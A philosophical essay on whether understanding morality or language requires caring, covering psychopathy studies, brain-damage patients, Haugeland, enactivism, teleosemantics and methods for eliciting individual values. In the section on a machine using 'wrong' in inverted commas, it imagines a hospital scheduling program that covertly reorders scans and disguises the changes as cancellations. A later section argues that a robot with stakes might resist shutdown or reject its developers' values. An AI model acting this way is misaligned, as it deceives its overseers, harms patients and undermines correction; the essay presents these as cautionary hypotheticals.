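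That conclusion is much stronger than the data support. For each dilemma, the men answered "Would you X?", which is about what they would do, not whether it is wrong. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* draws this distinction and concludes that psychopathic traits affect the choice. The Dutch study was also small. With 14 men in one group and 35 in the other, it had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The psychopaths did accept the harm more often in 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas where harming one person would benefit others, but the answers varied too much for this to be statistically significant.

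Pooling studies helps overcome the problem of small samples. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas like the trolley cases and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. A correlation of 0.16 corresponds to a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size, which is far too small for the Dutch study to detect reliably. So psychopaths probably differ slightly from other people on these tests, but nothing here suggests that they fail to understand what "wrong" means. The unusual choice in a trolley case is also to save the greater number, which many philosophers think is correct.

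Other tests look for a subtler gap in understanding. Most people distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, which depend on custom or authority. According to earlier research cited by Cima and colleagues, adult psychopaths tend to judge that wearing pyjamas to a restaurant is just as forbidden as hitting the waiter. But when Aharoni and colleagues told people that exactly half of the acts on a list were moral violations, higher total psychopathy scores didn't predict less accurate sorting of the acts. *Psychopaths and blame* gives two reasons not to treat this as evidence of ordinary moral understanding. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the answers, perhaps because intelligent people can pick up how others use a word. And people who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist sorted the acts less well.

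This comes close to testing for Hare's inverted commas. An experiment in *Beyond Trolleyology* also comes close. It asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathic people differed from others only in their own standards, psychopathy should have been related only to answers about personal acceptability. The results suggest that they differ in both their own standards and their understanding of society's.

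Someone who uses "wrong" in a detached way may also misjudge particular kinds of cases. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that people can answer the usual dilemmas by reasoning from abstract principles, without responding to anyone's distress. When the study separated physical harm from emotional distress, psychopathy affected judgements about frightening people but had little effect on judgements about injuring them. Someone who has rarely felt afraid may know that threats are "wrong" and still misjudge how bad a particular threat is.

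The claim that psychopaths don't care is also in doubt. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review of 66 studies of empathy in people assessed with the psychopathy checklist. Only 182 of 1,672 reported effects, or 11 per cent, were statistically significant, and the reviewers found little evidence that psychopathic people differ from others in their capacity for empathy. Counting significant results is crude because it ignores how large the effects are. Many of the tests also measured whether people could recognise an emotion in a face, which someone might do well without caring how the other person feels. But if psychopaths care more than their reputation suggests, they are poor examples of the amoralist.

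### Patients whose conduct changed after brain damage

In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio reported on a patient known as EVR, who seemed to have kept his social knowledge but lost the ability to live by it. He had been happily married and successful in his profession before surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain. Afterwards he went through two divorces and lost his money in disastrous business ventures. But in the laboratory he did as well as other people, or better, at thinking of ways to handle social situations, predicting their consequences and reasoning about moral dilemmas.

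The philosopher Adina Roskies used patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as a "walking counterexample" to internalism. She argued that they make ordinary moral judgements, but their skin doesn't show the usual electrical response to emotionally charged pictures or events, which she took as a sign that they lack motivation. She also argued that Smith's restricted internalism is true by definition if "practically rational" just means being disposed to do what one judges best, and that the patients are a counterexample to any more substantial version of internalism.

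Internalists have answered that the patients lack moral concepts, that they use moral words only in inverted commas, or that they do have some motivation. The last reply seems plausible for EVR. His missing skin response is weak evidence that he had no motivation at all, and he did at least as much damage to his own life as to anyone else's. He had trouble with decisions in general, so he isn't a clear case of indifference to morality.

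It is also uncertain how well such patients retain their knowledge. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* compared 20 of them with 9 patients who had damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes and 23 healthy volunteers. Only those with ventromedial damage were worse than the volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. So a patient who can explain why it is wrong to humiliate someone may not notice when he is doing it.

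The age at which the damage occurs also seems to matter. Two young adults who had suffered frontal damage before they were sixteen months old also behaved badly, but unlike EVR they did poorly on tests of social and moral reasoning. Two cases can't establish much, but they fit the idea that people need certain feelings to learn moral concepts and can go on using those concepts after the feelings have faded. Brink could accept this as a claim about how human beings learn.

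### A machine that uses "wrong" in inverted commas

Suppose internalism is true. In the hospital example, a scheduling program now has the functional goal of increasing donations. It has learned from years of complaints and committee minutes to predict, better than any manager could, which changes the staff will call wrong. It uses these predictions to bring donors' scans forward when the managers who would object are on holiday, and it records each change as a cancellation. When asked whether queue-jumping is wrong, it answers correctly and gives reasons.

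An internalist would deny that the program has judged anything to be wrong, since its answer doesn't motivate it. Perhaps it even lacks the full concept of wrongness, but neither conclusion would change how long the patients further down the list wait.

Dung makes the same point about a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism doesn't rule this out, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what will motivate a sufficiently clever machine. The second premise of the safety argument therefore depends on what "fully understands" means. If it means only being able to apply the word correctly, predict how others will apply it and explain why, a superintelligence would very likely qualify, but the first premise would be false even on the internalist's view, because an amoralist can do all of that.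 If it also requires motivation, the first premise holds, but being superintelligent is no reason to think the second does.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) had already allowed that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he points out that a machine could have all of that skill and lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires. He compares such a machine to Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational, but he could still be excellent at arranging for his pain to fall on Tuesdays. Smith's restriction to practically rational agents therefore doesn't help either, because a machine can be dangerous without being rational in that demanding sense.

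A better argument for safety would claim a causal link between becoming intelligent and becoming responsive to morality. Dung discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. If so, developers might find it hard to build a highly intelligent system that ignored morality, even though such a system is possible. The patients with early brain damage give slight support to this substantive linking premise. Dung replies, much as Bensinger did to Loosemore, that a machine could know and not care. He adds that developers can train current systems to excel at almost any reward, including a meaningless score in a video game. This evidence covers only narrow tasks, and he leaves open whether developers could use such arbitrary rewards to train a wide range of real-world abilities.

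Railton's suggestion is also weaker for a machine that learns "wrong" from what people write. If a child needs to feel sympathy or guilt to learn the word, the machine may not, because the people who wrote its training text had those feelings and were guided by them in what they called wrong. It can learn from their reactions, as the pickpocket learned how people feel about thieves.

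## The argument that only a being with something at stake can understand

Internalists tie caring to a few words, such as "good" and "wrong", while other writers tie it to language in general. These writers argue that a reader with nothing at stake can't understand a story about people, or perhaps any sentence, and that machines therefore don't understand what they read and write. They give reasons for this, so they are defending a linking premise rather than equivocating.

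### Haugeland and the frightened rat

Around 1970, the computer scientist Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that could hold a conversation in English about coloured blocks on a screen. According to The Universe of Discourse (2026), a blog, a user could tell it to put the pyramid on the big red cube, or ask the colour of the biggest cylinder that wasn't on the table. The blog also quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who argued in a 1985 book that SHRDLU did so well only because its world, where nobody minds where a block ends up, contained nothing that could require real understanding.

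In a 1979 essay, "Understanding Natural Language", Haugeland had explained what he thought was missing. He begins with the idea that readers make sense of a passage by relating it to some larger whole, and he distinguishes four kinds of "holism" according to what that whole is. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025, Continental Philosophy Review) explains them.

| Kind of holism | What a reader relates the passage to | Example |
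|---|---|---|
| Intentional interpretation | A fixed set of rules, and what has happened so far | A chess move makes sense only given the position that earlier moves produced |
| Common sense | Everyday knowledge, any part of which may suddenly be relevant | "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" |
| Situation | How events fit together and where they may lead | A clue in a mystery novel |
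| Existential | The reader's own concern with who she is | A story about a pet rat |

Grammar allows "it" in the raincoat sentence to refer to the bathtub. A reader rules this out because she knows that people hang wet coats where they can drip, which she wouldn't learn from a grammar book or a dictionary. Situations are even harder to interpret. A woman who keeps her coat on in a hospital waiting room may be cold, or she may be thinking of leaving before anyone calls her name, and the reader needs the rest of the story to know which.

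Lancaster University's course notes *The Prospects for AI* retell the story of a friend of Haugeland's whose white rat followed her around the campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that she might have crushed it by moving. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. Haugeland thinks most of the humour comes from her embarrassment. To be embarrassed, a being needs a sense of itself that is important to it and that an incident like this can compromise.

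He says much the same about guilt, folly and self-respect. He argues that only a being that cares about who it is can care about these things, and that "only such a being can read". His line that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn" made the essay famous.

His argument comes to this:

1. To understand an ordinary story, a reader must grasp what is at stake for the people in it.
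2. Only a being that has something at stake itself can grasp that.
3. Nothing is at stake for a computer.
4. So computers don't understand ordinary stories.

The second step is the linking premise, and Haugeland qualifies the steps on either side of it. He makes exceptions for a few narrow subjects, such as chess and airline reservations, though he thinks most ordinary conversation is "fraught with life and all its meanings". He also says that machines lack a personality "at present", so he doesn't rule out a computer that cares.

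The substitution test helps show how widely the argument applies. Haugeland claims that existential holism is essential to understanding any text that "(in a familiar sense) has any meaning". If he means any text with content, the claim covers the tide table for the silted harbour, which a person could read correctly without caring who she is. His exceptions suggest that he means texts about things that matter to people. In that case, the argument allows that machines could understand "The scan is on Thursday" as a booking, the way the clerk does, but implies that they would have trouble with a letter in which the patient tells her sister about it.

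### Care as a way of being

Computers were bad at all of this in 1979, but Lemelin accepts that language models now appear to meet the conditions for the first three kinds of holism. When he asked ChatGPT, it answered that the raincoat was wet, and that the sentence would be confusing if the wet thing were the bathtub. He reports that researchers who had run the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense that uses ambiguous pronouns of this sort, now concede that language models have overcome it.

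Lemelin rejects the natural conclusion that such a model has most of what understanding needs and lacks only a sense of self. He calls this view "additive", a term he borrows from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who argues that human perception isn't animal perception with reason added on top, because being rational changes how people perceive. Lemelin thinks caring changes reading in the same way. A common reply is that a machine might understand in its own way, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. But Lemelin denies that a person who reads and a machine that processes text are exercising the same ability by different means.

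Lemelin bases this on his reading of Martin Heidegger, who used "care" to name the way human life extends through time. People find themselves in a world they didn't choose, are busy with what is in front of them, and see themselves in terms of what they might become. Lemelin connects common sense with that inherited past, fixed rules with the present, and the sense of a situation with the future. How the patient takes the hospital's message depends on what she knows about scans, what she has to do this week, and the life she hopes to have. He argues that these can't be separated, so engineers can't supply them one at a time.

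Having a stake in this sense is very demanding. Lemelin's example is a biologist who cares about getting things right. She has to be ready to give up a result if others can't reproduce it, and even the framework she has built her career on if it stops working. She risks her whole way of making sense of her subject and herself. Haugeland discusses a similar idea in an interview with Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, where he says that responsibility is the defining feature of human intelligence. This responsibility includes abandoning a theory that doesn't fit the observations, and deciding between what one is told to do and what one ought to do.

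Winograd came to doubt that computers should imitate people. Evgeny Morozov describes in Boston Review (2024) how Winograd turned in the 1980s to tools that would help people think and work together. With Fernando Flores, he developed the Coordinator, office software in which people labelled a message as a request, a promise or an order. Winograd replied to Morozov's essay that December in "Machines of Caring Grace" (listed in the newsletter Sendfull).

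In the slides for a later talk, *What's up with AI*, Winograd (2025) puts care at the centre of the difference between people and computers. He lists ten candidates for that difference, including understanding, desire and meaning, and then adds "Care". He quotes Rousse and Spivak, who say that people already care for things before they stop to think about their values. Topos Institute's *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025) adds that caring leads people to ask what is worth doing, including which tasks are worth automating.

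Winograd concludes from this that it is naive to assume there are general "human values" which people can put into words once and for all and then have a machine optimise. Raising a child or mending a friendship has no definite best solution that someone could write down in advance. This is a good objection to any plan that relies on a list of values, but it doesn't depend on whether machines understand anything. He suggests proceeding step by step with "guardrails" against particular kinds of response, and these can work even on a machine that cares about nothing.

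### Living things and robots that can come to harm

Enactivists, who belong to a movement in cognitive science, argue that much simpler beings than Haugeland's reader have something at stake. A bacterium swims towards sugar. The sugar is food only in relation to the bacterium, which has to keep rebuilding itself or fall apart. Enactivists call this self-production "autopoiesis", and describe it as adaptive if the organism can also respond to getting closer to danger before it's too late. The bacterium's existence is precarious, so unlike a stone, it has something to lose, and some things are good or bad for the bacterium itself.

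In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, Froese and Taguchi (2019) start from this tradition but don't think adaptive self-production is enough. They treat symbol grounding, the Chinese Room and the difficulty of programming a machine to tell what is relevant as parts of one "problem of meaning". In a report published with the paper, a reviewer suggested specifying semantic content, but Froese and Taguchi declined because meaning might also be a matter of relevance, without any content.

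That choice is explicit and deliberate, but it leaves a gap, because sugar can be relevant to a bacterium that understands no sentences. The reviewer also points out that an enactive definition of agency discussed in the paper doesn't include the claim that agency brings semantic understanding. So even if a being needs a precarious existence to understand language, it clearly needs much more.

Froese and Taguchi add indeterminacy to the argument. If the physical state of an organism and its surroundings settles everything it does, they argue, then what things mean to it can't make any further difference. They want a conception of nature that leaves some room for the organism's point of view, and they think the mathematics of quantum physics might help describe it. The reviewer replies that an artificial agent could make its decisions using a quantum model and still not grasp what it was doing,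 and that someone who couldn't have acted otherwise might still know exactly why they acted. Both replies seem right, and the second suggests that understanding doesn't require this kind of freedom.

*The Problem of Meaning*, a paper in Frontiers in Neurorobotics, has a more practical proposal. It suggests building machines whose patterns of movement and perception sustain themselves, much as a habit does, so that the machine has values and goals of its own. To describe such machines mathematically, it uses the free energy principle, which treats anything that lasts as keeping its "surprise" low. In the simplest case, the surprise of an observation *o* is:

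surprise = −ln P(*o*)

Suppose a robot's internal model gives a probability of 0.9 to finding its battery more than half full and 0.1 to finding it emptier. Under the free-energy principle, the surprise of each outcome is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which is about 0.11 for the fuller battery and 2.3 for the emptier one. The robot therefore lowers its surprise by going to the charger. Critics say that such systems don't learn from their own history as organisms do, or that the principle doesn't account for how an agent, rather than its surroundings, initiates its actions. The paper argues that it's too early to conclude that the principle and enactivism are incompatible. But the formula describes only a functional goal, rather than anything at stake for the robot.

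In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, who had studied the patient EVR, proposed building robots that regulate their own condition, as living bodies do. A living body keeps its temperature, water and energy within the limits it needs to survive, which biologists call homeostasis. The robots would be made from soft materials that can be damaged, and sensors would cover them. Signals about a robot's condition would play the part that feelings play in an animal, and the robot might come to care about what it does. Man and Damasio hoped that this would also help the robots cope with a wider range of surroundings.

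Theories differ on whether such a robot has the stake that understanding supposedly requires. Damage to the robot's skin is the sort of thing Man and Damasio have in mind. But Lemelin says explicitly that he doesn't mean biological self-preservation by finitude. On his view, the robot would also have to be able to question its whole way of living, which most animals presumably can't do either.

### Purpose without felt concern

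Teleosemantics explains content by purpose rather than by care. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, who developed the theory in the 1980s, gives the example of a beaver slapping the water with its tail, which makes other beavers dive. Beavers still do this because, often enough in the past, there was danger when one slapped, and those that dived survived. For Millikan, a signal's content is the condition that must hold for the response to do what it was selected for, so the slap means danger.

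A beaver obviously has something at stake, but the explanation of meaning doesn't depend on that. Engineers could make many slightly different versions of a spam filter, keep those that flag the right messages, and delete the rest. The flag would then have the function of marking spam, and it would be mistaken if it marked a hospital's message about a scan. As far as anyone can tell, a deleted version would have lost nothing from its own point of view.

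Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, has adopted teleosemantics in roughly this form: the content of a symbol is whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. One of his reasons concerns mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells you about another. For a map *M* and a territory *T*, it is:

*I*(*M*; *T*) = Σ P(*m*, *t*) log₂ [P(*m*, *t*) / (P(*m*) P(*t*))]

The sum runs over every combination of a state *m* of the map and a state *t* of the territory. Suppose a board on a hospital ward always correctly records whether each bed is occupied, and half of the beds are occupied. For each bed, the two nonzero terms in the sum are each 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.5, so the board carries one bit of information about the bed. But swapping *M* and *T* doesn't change the result, so the bed also carries one bit about the board. Mutual information therefore can't explain why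 the board is about the beds and not the other way round. Demski's answer is that the nurses change the board to fit the beds. If they moved patients to fit the board, the board would be a list of instructions.

An obvious objection is that this only moves the problem to the nurses, whose thoughts must also get their content from somewhere. Demski replies that some optimisation, such as natural selection, requires no mind. He even allows for a process that optimises its records for accuracy and serves no larger goal. Such a process would be odd, but it would still have beliefs.

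The theory bears on alignment because it concerns what an AI system's statements have been optimised for. If a system chose every statement purely for its effect on the hearer, none would have been optimised for accuracy, and by this theory they might lack the relevant kind of content. Demski thinks a system that pursues goals can avoid this by making accuracy a dependable subgoal when it communicates. He suggests asking how AI systems could join a community of speakers who check one another's words and object to lies.

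An enactivist can answer that the filter's purpose belongs to its engineers, much as Müller asked for whom a robot's success is a success. The reply is that a heart has the function of pumping blood, although nobody gave it that function and it has no desires. This seems enough to defend the idea that signals can have content without stakes. It doesn't prove that the filter *understands* the word "spam", which few people would claim. Haugeland's premise could therefore be true of understanding even if it's false of content.

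### Whether a reader has to care

A child can follow a story about a miser who weeps over a lost coin without caring about the coin, so Haugeland's second step can't require readers to care about the same things as the characters. More plausibly, the child has to know from her own experience what it is to mind losing something.

A good argument for this is that embarrassing situations have no outward feature in common. The woman with the rat would not have been embarrassed to take off her jeans at a swimming pool, and someone else might be mortified to be caught singing in a lift. A reader who cares how others see her can imagine herself in the same position and notice how she would feel. Without that ability, she would have to learn from other people's accounts which situations embarrass whom.

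But people do learn about feelings from other people's accounts. A midwife who has never given birth can become very good at telling what frightens women in labour. Haugeland could reply that the midwife has been frightened of other things and can extend that experience, whereas a machine has no fear to extend. The disagreement is then over whether other people's accounts can replace experience or only add to it. Language models have an enormous number of these accounts to learn from.

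The computer scientist John McCarthy had a different test of understanding. His paper *An Example for Natural Language Understanding and the AI Problems It Raises* uses a newspaper story about a 61-year-old furniture salesman whom robbers pushed down a lift shaft. McCarthy tries to state what a person who has understood the story knows about the event, including what mattered to the salesman, such as his wish to get out alive. But a reader could know all of this without caring whether he did. On McCarthy's approach, caring may help a reader gain this knowledge, but it is not part of understanding the story.

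Whether the success of language models counts against Haugeland depends on what his premise predicts. If it predicts that a reader with no stakes will get stories wrong, it explains why the programs of the 1970s were so poor, but the success of today's models is evidence against it unless they have stakes. Lemelin's concessions about the first three kinds of holism are some evidence of this sort, but they don't settle the fourth. The rat story wouldn't be a good test either, because it has been in print for decades with Haugeland's explanation of why it's funny, and a model may simply have learned the explanation.

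New stories that leave the important thing unsaid would be a better test. For example, a patient waters all her plants twice on the morning of her scan. Most readers would infer that she is nervous, or afraid she won't come home that evening. If she is flying to Lisbon straight after the scan, she may only be making sure the plants have enough water while she is away. A model that interpreted hundreds of such stories correctly, and changed its answers when a detail like the flight changed, would be good at modelling what matters to people, whether or not anything mattered to the model.

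Lemelin would say that even perfect answers would not amount to understanding. This is a coherent view about what understanding is, and no test of this kind could refute it. But it no longer explains why machines fail at stories, because it is compatible with their never failing. Lemelin also says that models are indifferent to the stakes of language because they lack a world. This follows from the theory if it means only that nothing matters to them. But if it means that they will behave carelessly, it has to be tested against their good behaviour as well as their bad.

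### A machine with stakes of its own

If the linking premise is true and only a being with something at stake can understand what matters to people, it may seem that engineers should give machines stakes to align them. An article in Epoché Magazine (2023) proposes using the ideas of Heidegger and Haugeland to make AI models more responsible by strengthening their capacity to heed finitude and time. It expresses the hope that we might eventually make computers give a damn.

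However, a machine can care about the wrong things. Suppose the makers of the linen robot on the children's ward rebuild it along Man and Damasio's lines, with a soft skin that water damages and internal signals that work like pain. It now has something to lose, and let us grant that it therefore understands what it would mean to the parents if their child swallowed the tablets. The bottle has rolled to the far side of a wet floor. Whether the robot crosses the floor to get it depends on how much the child matters to it compared with its own skin, and its makers have given it no reason to care about anything but its skin.

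If alignment requires understanding, and understanding requires having something at stake, then alignment requires having something at stake. It doesn't follow that having something at stake is enough for alignment, since a blackmailer has a lot at stake and understands his victims well, but uses that understanding to harm them.

To deal with this, Man and Damasio also suggest tying a robot's feelings to the feelings of others, which they argue would make it behave ethically and sociably. This may be the most promising part of their proposal, but it would have to be engineered separately. A builder could leave it out, or make the robot feel better when people feel worse. Even a well-meaning robot would need some judgement about whose feelings count and when. For example, a robot that suffered whenever a child cried might stop a nurse from giving an injection.

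Giving a machine stakes could also make it harder to switch off. Stuart Russell argued that a capable machine will tend to protect itself as a means to whatever goal it has. A machine like the one Man and Damasio describe would have survival as a goal in itself, so it could have a reason to resist being switched off even when its work was finished. Switching it off might also wrong it, which gives people a new reason to hesitate.

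Haugeland's kind of stake raises a different difficulty, because a machine that could take responsibility in his sense could decide that it ought not to do what it was told. This would be welcome if someone ordered it to poison a patient. But it could also reject the values its developers taught it, as the biologist may reject the framework in which she trained, and it might not replace them with better ones. Anyone who mainly wants AI systems to follow instructions and accept correction therefore has some reason to prefer machines without this kind of stake.

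If the premise is true, today's language models probably understand nothing, but that wouldn't make them harmless, because a machine can do damage with only a functional goal. Searle's argument failed for the same reason. Lemelin himself warns that models' indifference can have terrible consequences, and cites a lawsuit in which a mother says that a chatbot led her son to kill himself.

Even if the argument is right, models can still be useful. If a patient asks a model to translate her hospital letter into French, the accuracy of the translation doesn't depend on whether the model "reads" in Haugeland's sense. The lack of a stake is a defect in itself only when someone wants to matter to the machine. Winograd's slides include a report about a talking toy called Grem. Emma, a four-year-old, told Grem that she loved it, as she tells all her cuddly toys, and it answered that it loved her too.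 At bedtime she told her mother that Grem would always be there for her and that they would have to take good care of it. Grem's reply suited the conversation, but it was false if nothing matters to Grem.

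## Whether language records what matters to a particular person

People have written many accounts of what frightens, pleases and embarrasses them, and a machine may be able to learn from these what people usually care about. But the presence of human values in the text, in this general sense, doesn't show that a model trained on it knows what matters to a particular person. Whether language records what matters to her depends on whether she has said what it is, whether she was right, and whether it is still true.

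### What Facebook had recorded

On 24 December 2014, the web designer Eric Meyer found an invitation in his Facebook feed to make a "Year in Review", a collection of highlights from the past year. It read "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" and showed a photograph of his daughter Rebecca against a party background. Rebecca had died that June, on her sixth birthday, according to MPR News' *Facebook finds not everyone likes 'Year in Review' app* (2014). In *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, Meyer (2014) explains that he had avoided making a review because he knew what kind of year he'd had.

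KSL's *Facebook's 'Year in Review' brings up tragic events* says that the program assembled these reviews partly from "likes" and comments, and that Facebook apologised to Meyer. PBS points out that such popularity measures engagement, not circumstances. The program had recorded that many people responded to the photograph, but not why they responded or whether Meyer wanted to see it that afternoon.

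The record was accurate in what it showed. Meyer says "True enough" of the claim that his year had looked like that, and the photograph may well have been the most important one he posted. He also doubts that a program can easily tell whether a picture got many likes because it was hilarious, astounding or heartbreaking.

A reader who commented on his post thought this part of the problem was easy, because Facebook could check whether words like "sorry" or "condolences" appeared in at least 10 per cent of the comments on a picture. A language model could now do this much better by inferring from the comments that someone had died. So some of the missing information was probably already there in words.

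Other comments under the post suggest that software could interpret condolences perfectly and still fail to show a loss the way the bereaved person wants. One commenter's review began and ended with pictures of a father who had died that year. It hurt, but the commenter published it to share what the year had really been like. Another, whose mother had died in February, complained that her review started in the spring, which seemed to erase the loss. A third kept seeing a picture of their dead parents at a dance, and wanted to keep it but look at it only by choice. No single rule about pictures of the dead would have suited all three. If Facebook had hidden every bereavement, more people would have had the second commenter's complaint.

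### Meaning as connection

The philosopher Drew Chastain has an account of what the missing information would be about. His paper "Deep Personal Meaning" (in *Philosophy and Meaning in Life Vol.3*, edited by Morioka, 2021) starts from remarks like "my relationship with my parents is very meaningful to me". He argues that people judge something personally meaningful when they think it gives them a sense of connection to the world, to other people or to themselves. He accepts that "connection" is a metaphor and explains it partly through its opposite, feeling alienated, empty, fake or bored.

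Chastain separates personal meaning from impersonal meaning. People may call a new law meaningful because it does a lot of good, even if nobody is attached to it. If the legislators who worked hardest on it are attached to it, it is also personally meaningful to them. He adds that personal meaning needn't involve a goal. A place or a memory can connect someone with her past without giving her anything to do.

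On this account, Facebook lacked a fact about how the photograph related to Meyer at that time, which it could not have learned by inspecting the photograph alone. Who brings up a photograph and when may matter as much as what it shows. A father might feel close to his daughter when he takes her picture out of a drawer, but distant from her when the same picture turns up among balloons.

Connection is narrower than personal significance. The invitation mattered to Meyer because it hurt him, and a scan can matter to a patient without connecting her to anything. But Chastain's account gives a good idea of what one would have to find out: what a person is attached to, and whether a given thing brings her closer to it on a given occasion.

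### The word, the group and the person

The word "birthday" shows how far apart three kinds of knowledge can be.

| What one might know | Example | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| What a word usually evokes | "Birthday" suggests cake and good wishes | Text in which people use the word |
| What a group values | Most people in a country like their friends to remember the day | Surveys, and what members of the group write |
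| What matters to one person | A mother whose son died on his birthday wants nobody to mention the date, or wants everyone to | What she says and does |

Training on text teaches a language model the emotional connotations of words, and probably a good deal about what large groups value. The text records what matters to a particular mother only if she wrote about it. Even if developers trained a model on her published diary, the model wouldn't identify her as its author if she started a conversation without giving her name.

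Inferring your values from human values therefore requires a further premise, that what matters to people in general also matters to you. This is often true. Nearly every parent would be devastated to lose a child, and a system with only that information could have identified a party background as a bad idea, but it could not have distinguished between the three bereaved readers.

How well a group's values predict an individual's depends on the value. Some figures on this come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded their 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. People described their values in their own words and used a slider to rate how important it was for a model to be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then held six conversations each, two about anything they liked, two about something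 important to them, and two about something that people around them would disagree over.

Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with their favourite model. The researchers recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Afterwards, participants rated how well that model had done on each quality and how much each quality had influenced their choice.

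People in the survey largely agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed widely about whether it was important for a model to be aligned with values at all. The average rating for this was 54, with a standard deviation of 26. The standard deviation is the typical error if you guess the group average for every person. If answers were spread evenly over the whole scale, it would be about 29, so the average is very little help in predicting any particular participant's answer.

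Knowing more about the person's background helps somewhat. Kirk and colleagues found that some aspects of identity, such as where people were born, had a significant effect on which topics they raised, but every topic included messages from people with many different backgrounds. Only English speakers took part, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people, so the dataset is a limited guide even to what groups prefer.

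It is most useful for this question because it links each rating to an anonymous person's profile. A developer could use it to study how to fit a model to an individual instead of an average. But it mostly records how people like a chatbot to answer. Common values in the self-descriptions were honesty, hard work and empathy. All three of the bereaved readers could have endorsed these, but that would not have helped Facebook choose which pictures to show them.

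### From an interview to a values card

Another way to get the missing information is to interview people. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman developed a method for this at the Meaning Alignment Institute and described it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They wanted an "alignment target", which is data that developers can turn into an objective for training a model.

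Klingefjord and colleagues begin with the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Suppose you are looking for a restaurant where you can catch up with an old friend. You want it to be open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Both are criteria, but only the second reflects something you care about for its own sake. They then define a value as a set of such criteria that people often attend to together in a certain kind of choice. This makes values much more specific than single words. Two people who both say they value honesty may attend to different things, one to the strength of her evidence and the other to whether her words feel true to who she is.

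Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider when answering.

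People tend to reply with a rule or a slogan, so the chatbot asks follow-up questions. It can ask what good thing the rule protects, for a time when the participant lived by it, or about someone they admire for living by it. In each case it asks what the person was paying attention to. When it has enough answers, it checks that they describe more than a means to an end and writes a "values card" with a title, a short instruction to ChatGPT and a list of things to attend to. The participant can ask for changes.

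The published example begins with a woman who answers the abortion question by saying it would be murder. Asked about a difficult decision of her own, she says she once thought she was pregnant in college and would have had an abortion, because she was mostly concerned about herself. She remembers how scared she was. Her faith has since matured, and she has changed her mind. She now tries to think about how others would feel, and turns to the Bible when she doesn't know what to do.

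This is much more than anyone could have learned from her opening slogan or from a survey question about abortion. But most of it is missing from the card, titled "Religious Adherence". The card lists situations where religious beliefs guide the user, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. It doesn't mention her fear in college or her concern for other people's feelings.

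She accepted the card on the condition that ChatGPT apply it only to Christians, because she thought it would be wrong to encourage anyone in another faith. The chatbot replied that her card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone. She refused again, then agreed to it "only with fellow Christians". The chatbot's assurance was misleading, because the study aimed to build a shared target from everyone's cards, including hers.

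### Building the moral graph

To combine the cards, the method first merges those that express the same value. A program compares each new card with the existing ones and asks a language model whether people following the two cards would attend to exactly the same things. If so, the participant sees the existing card and says whether it fits. When Klingefjord and colleagues later asked people about the merged cards, 95 per cent felt well represented by theirs.

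The next step is to compare cards. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. The first might clarify what was important about the second all along, or balance it against something else. GPT-4 writes short stories about imaginary people who move from one value to another. In one, a parent begins by trying to instil discipline, realises that the aim was always the child's sense of achievement, and decides that sparking curiosity serves that aim better. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If most people agree, an arrow labelled with the context is added to the moral graph from the first value to the second.

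The moral graph is the network of cards and arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages, to find the wisest values for a context. PageRank gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a card that has strong support.

Suppose there are arrows from three cards to card A, and a single arrow from card A to card D. If we simply count arrows, A beats D by three to one. In the basic version of PageRank, each card passes on 0.85 of its score. If a card with no arrows pointing to it scores 1, then:

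A = 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55

D = 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 ≈ 4.02

So D wins, because people judged it wiser than a card that was judged wiser than three others. This assumes that if A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, then D is wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues have some evidence that this holds over one step, but say the assumption needs more research.

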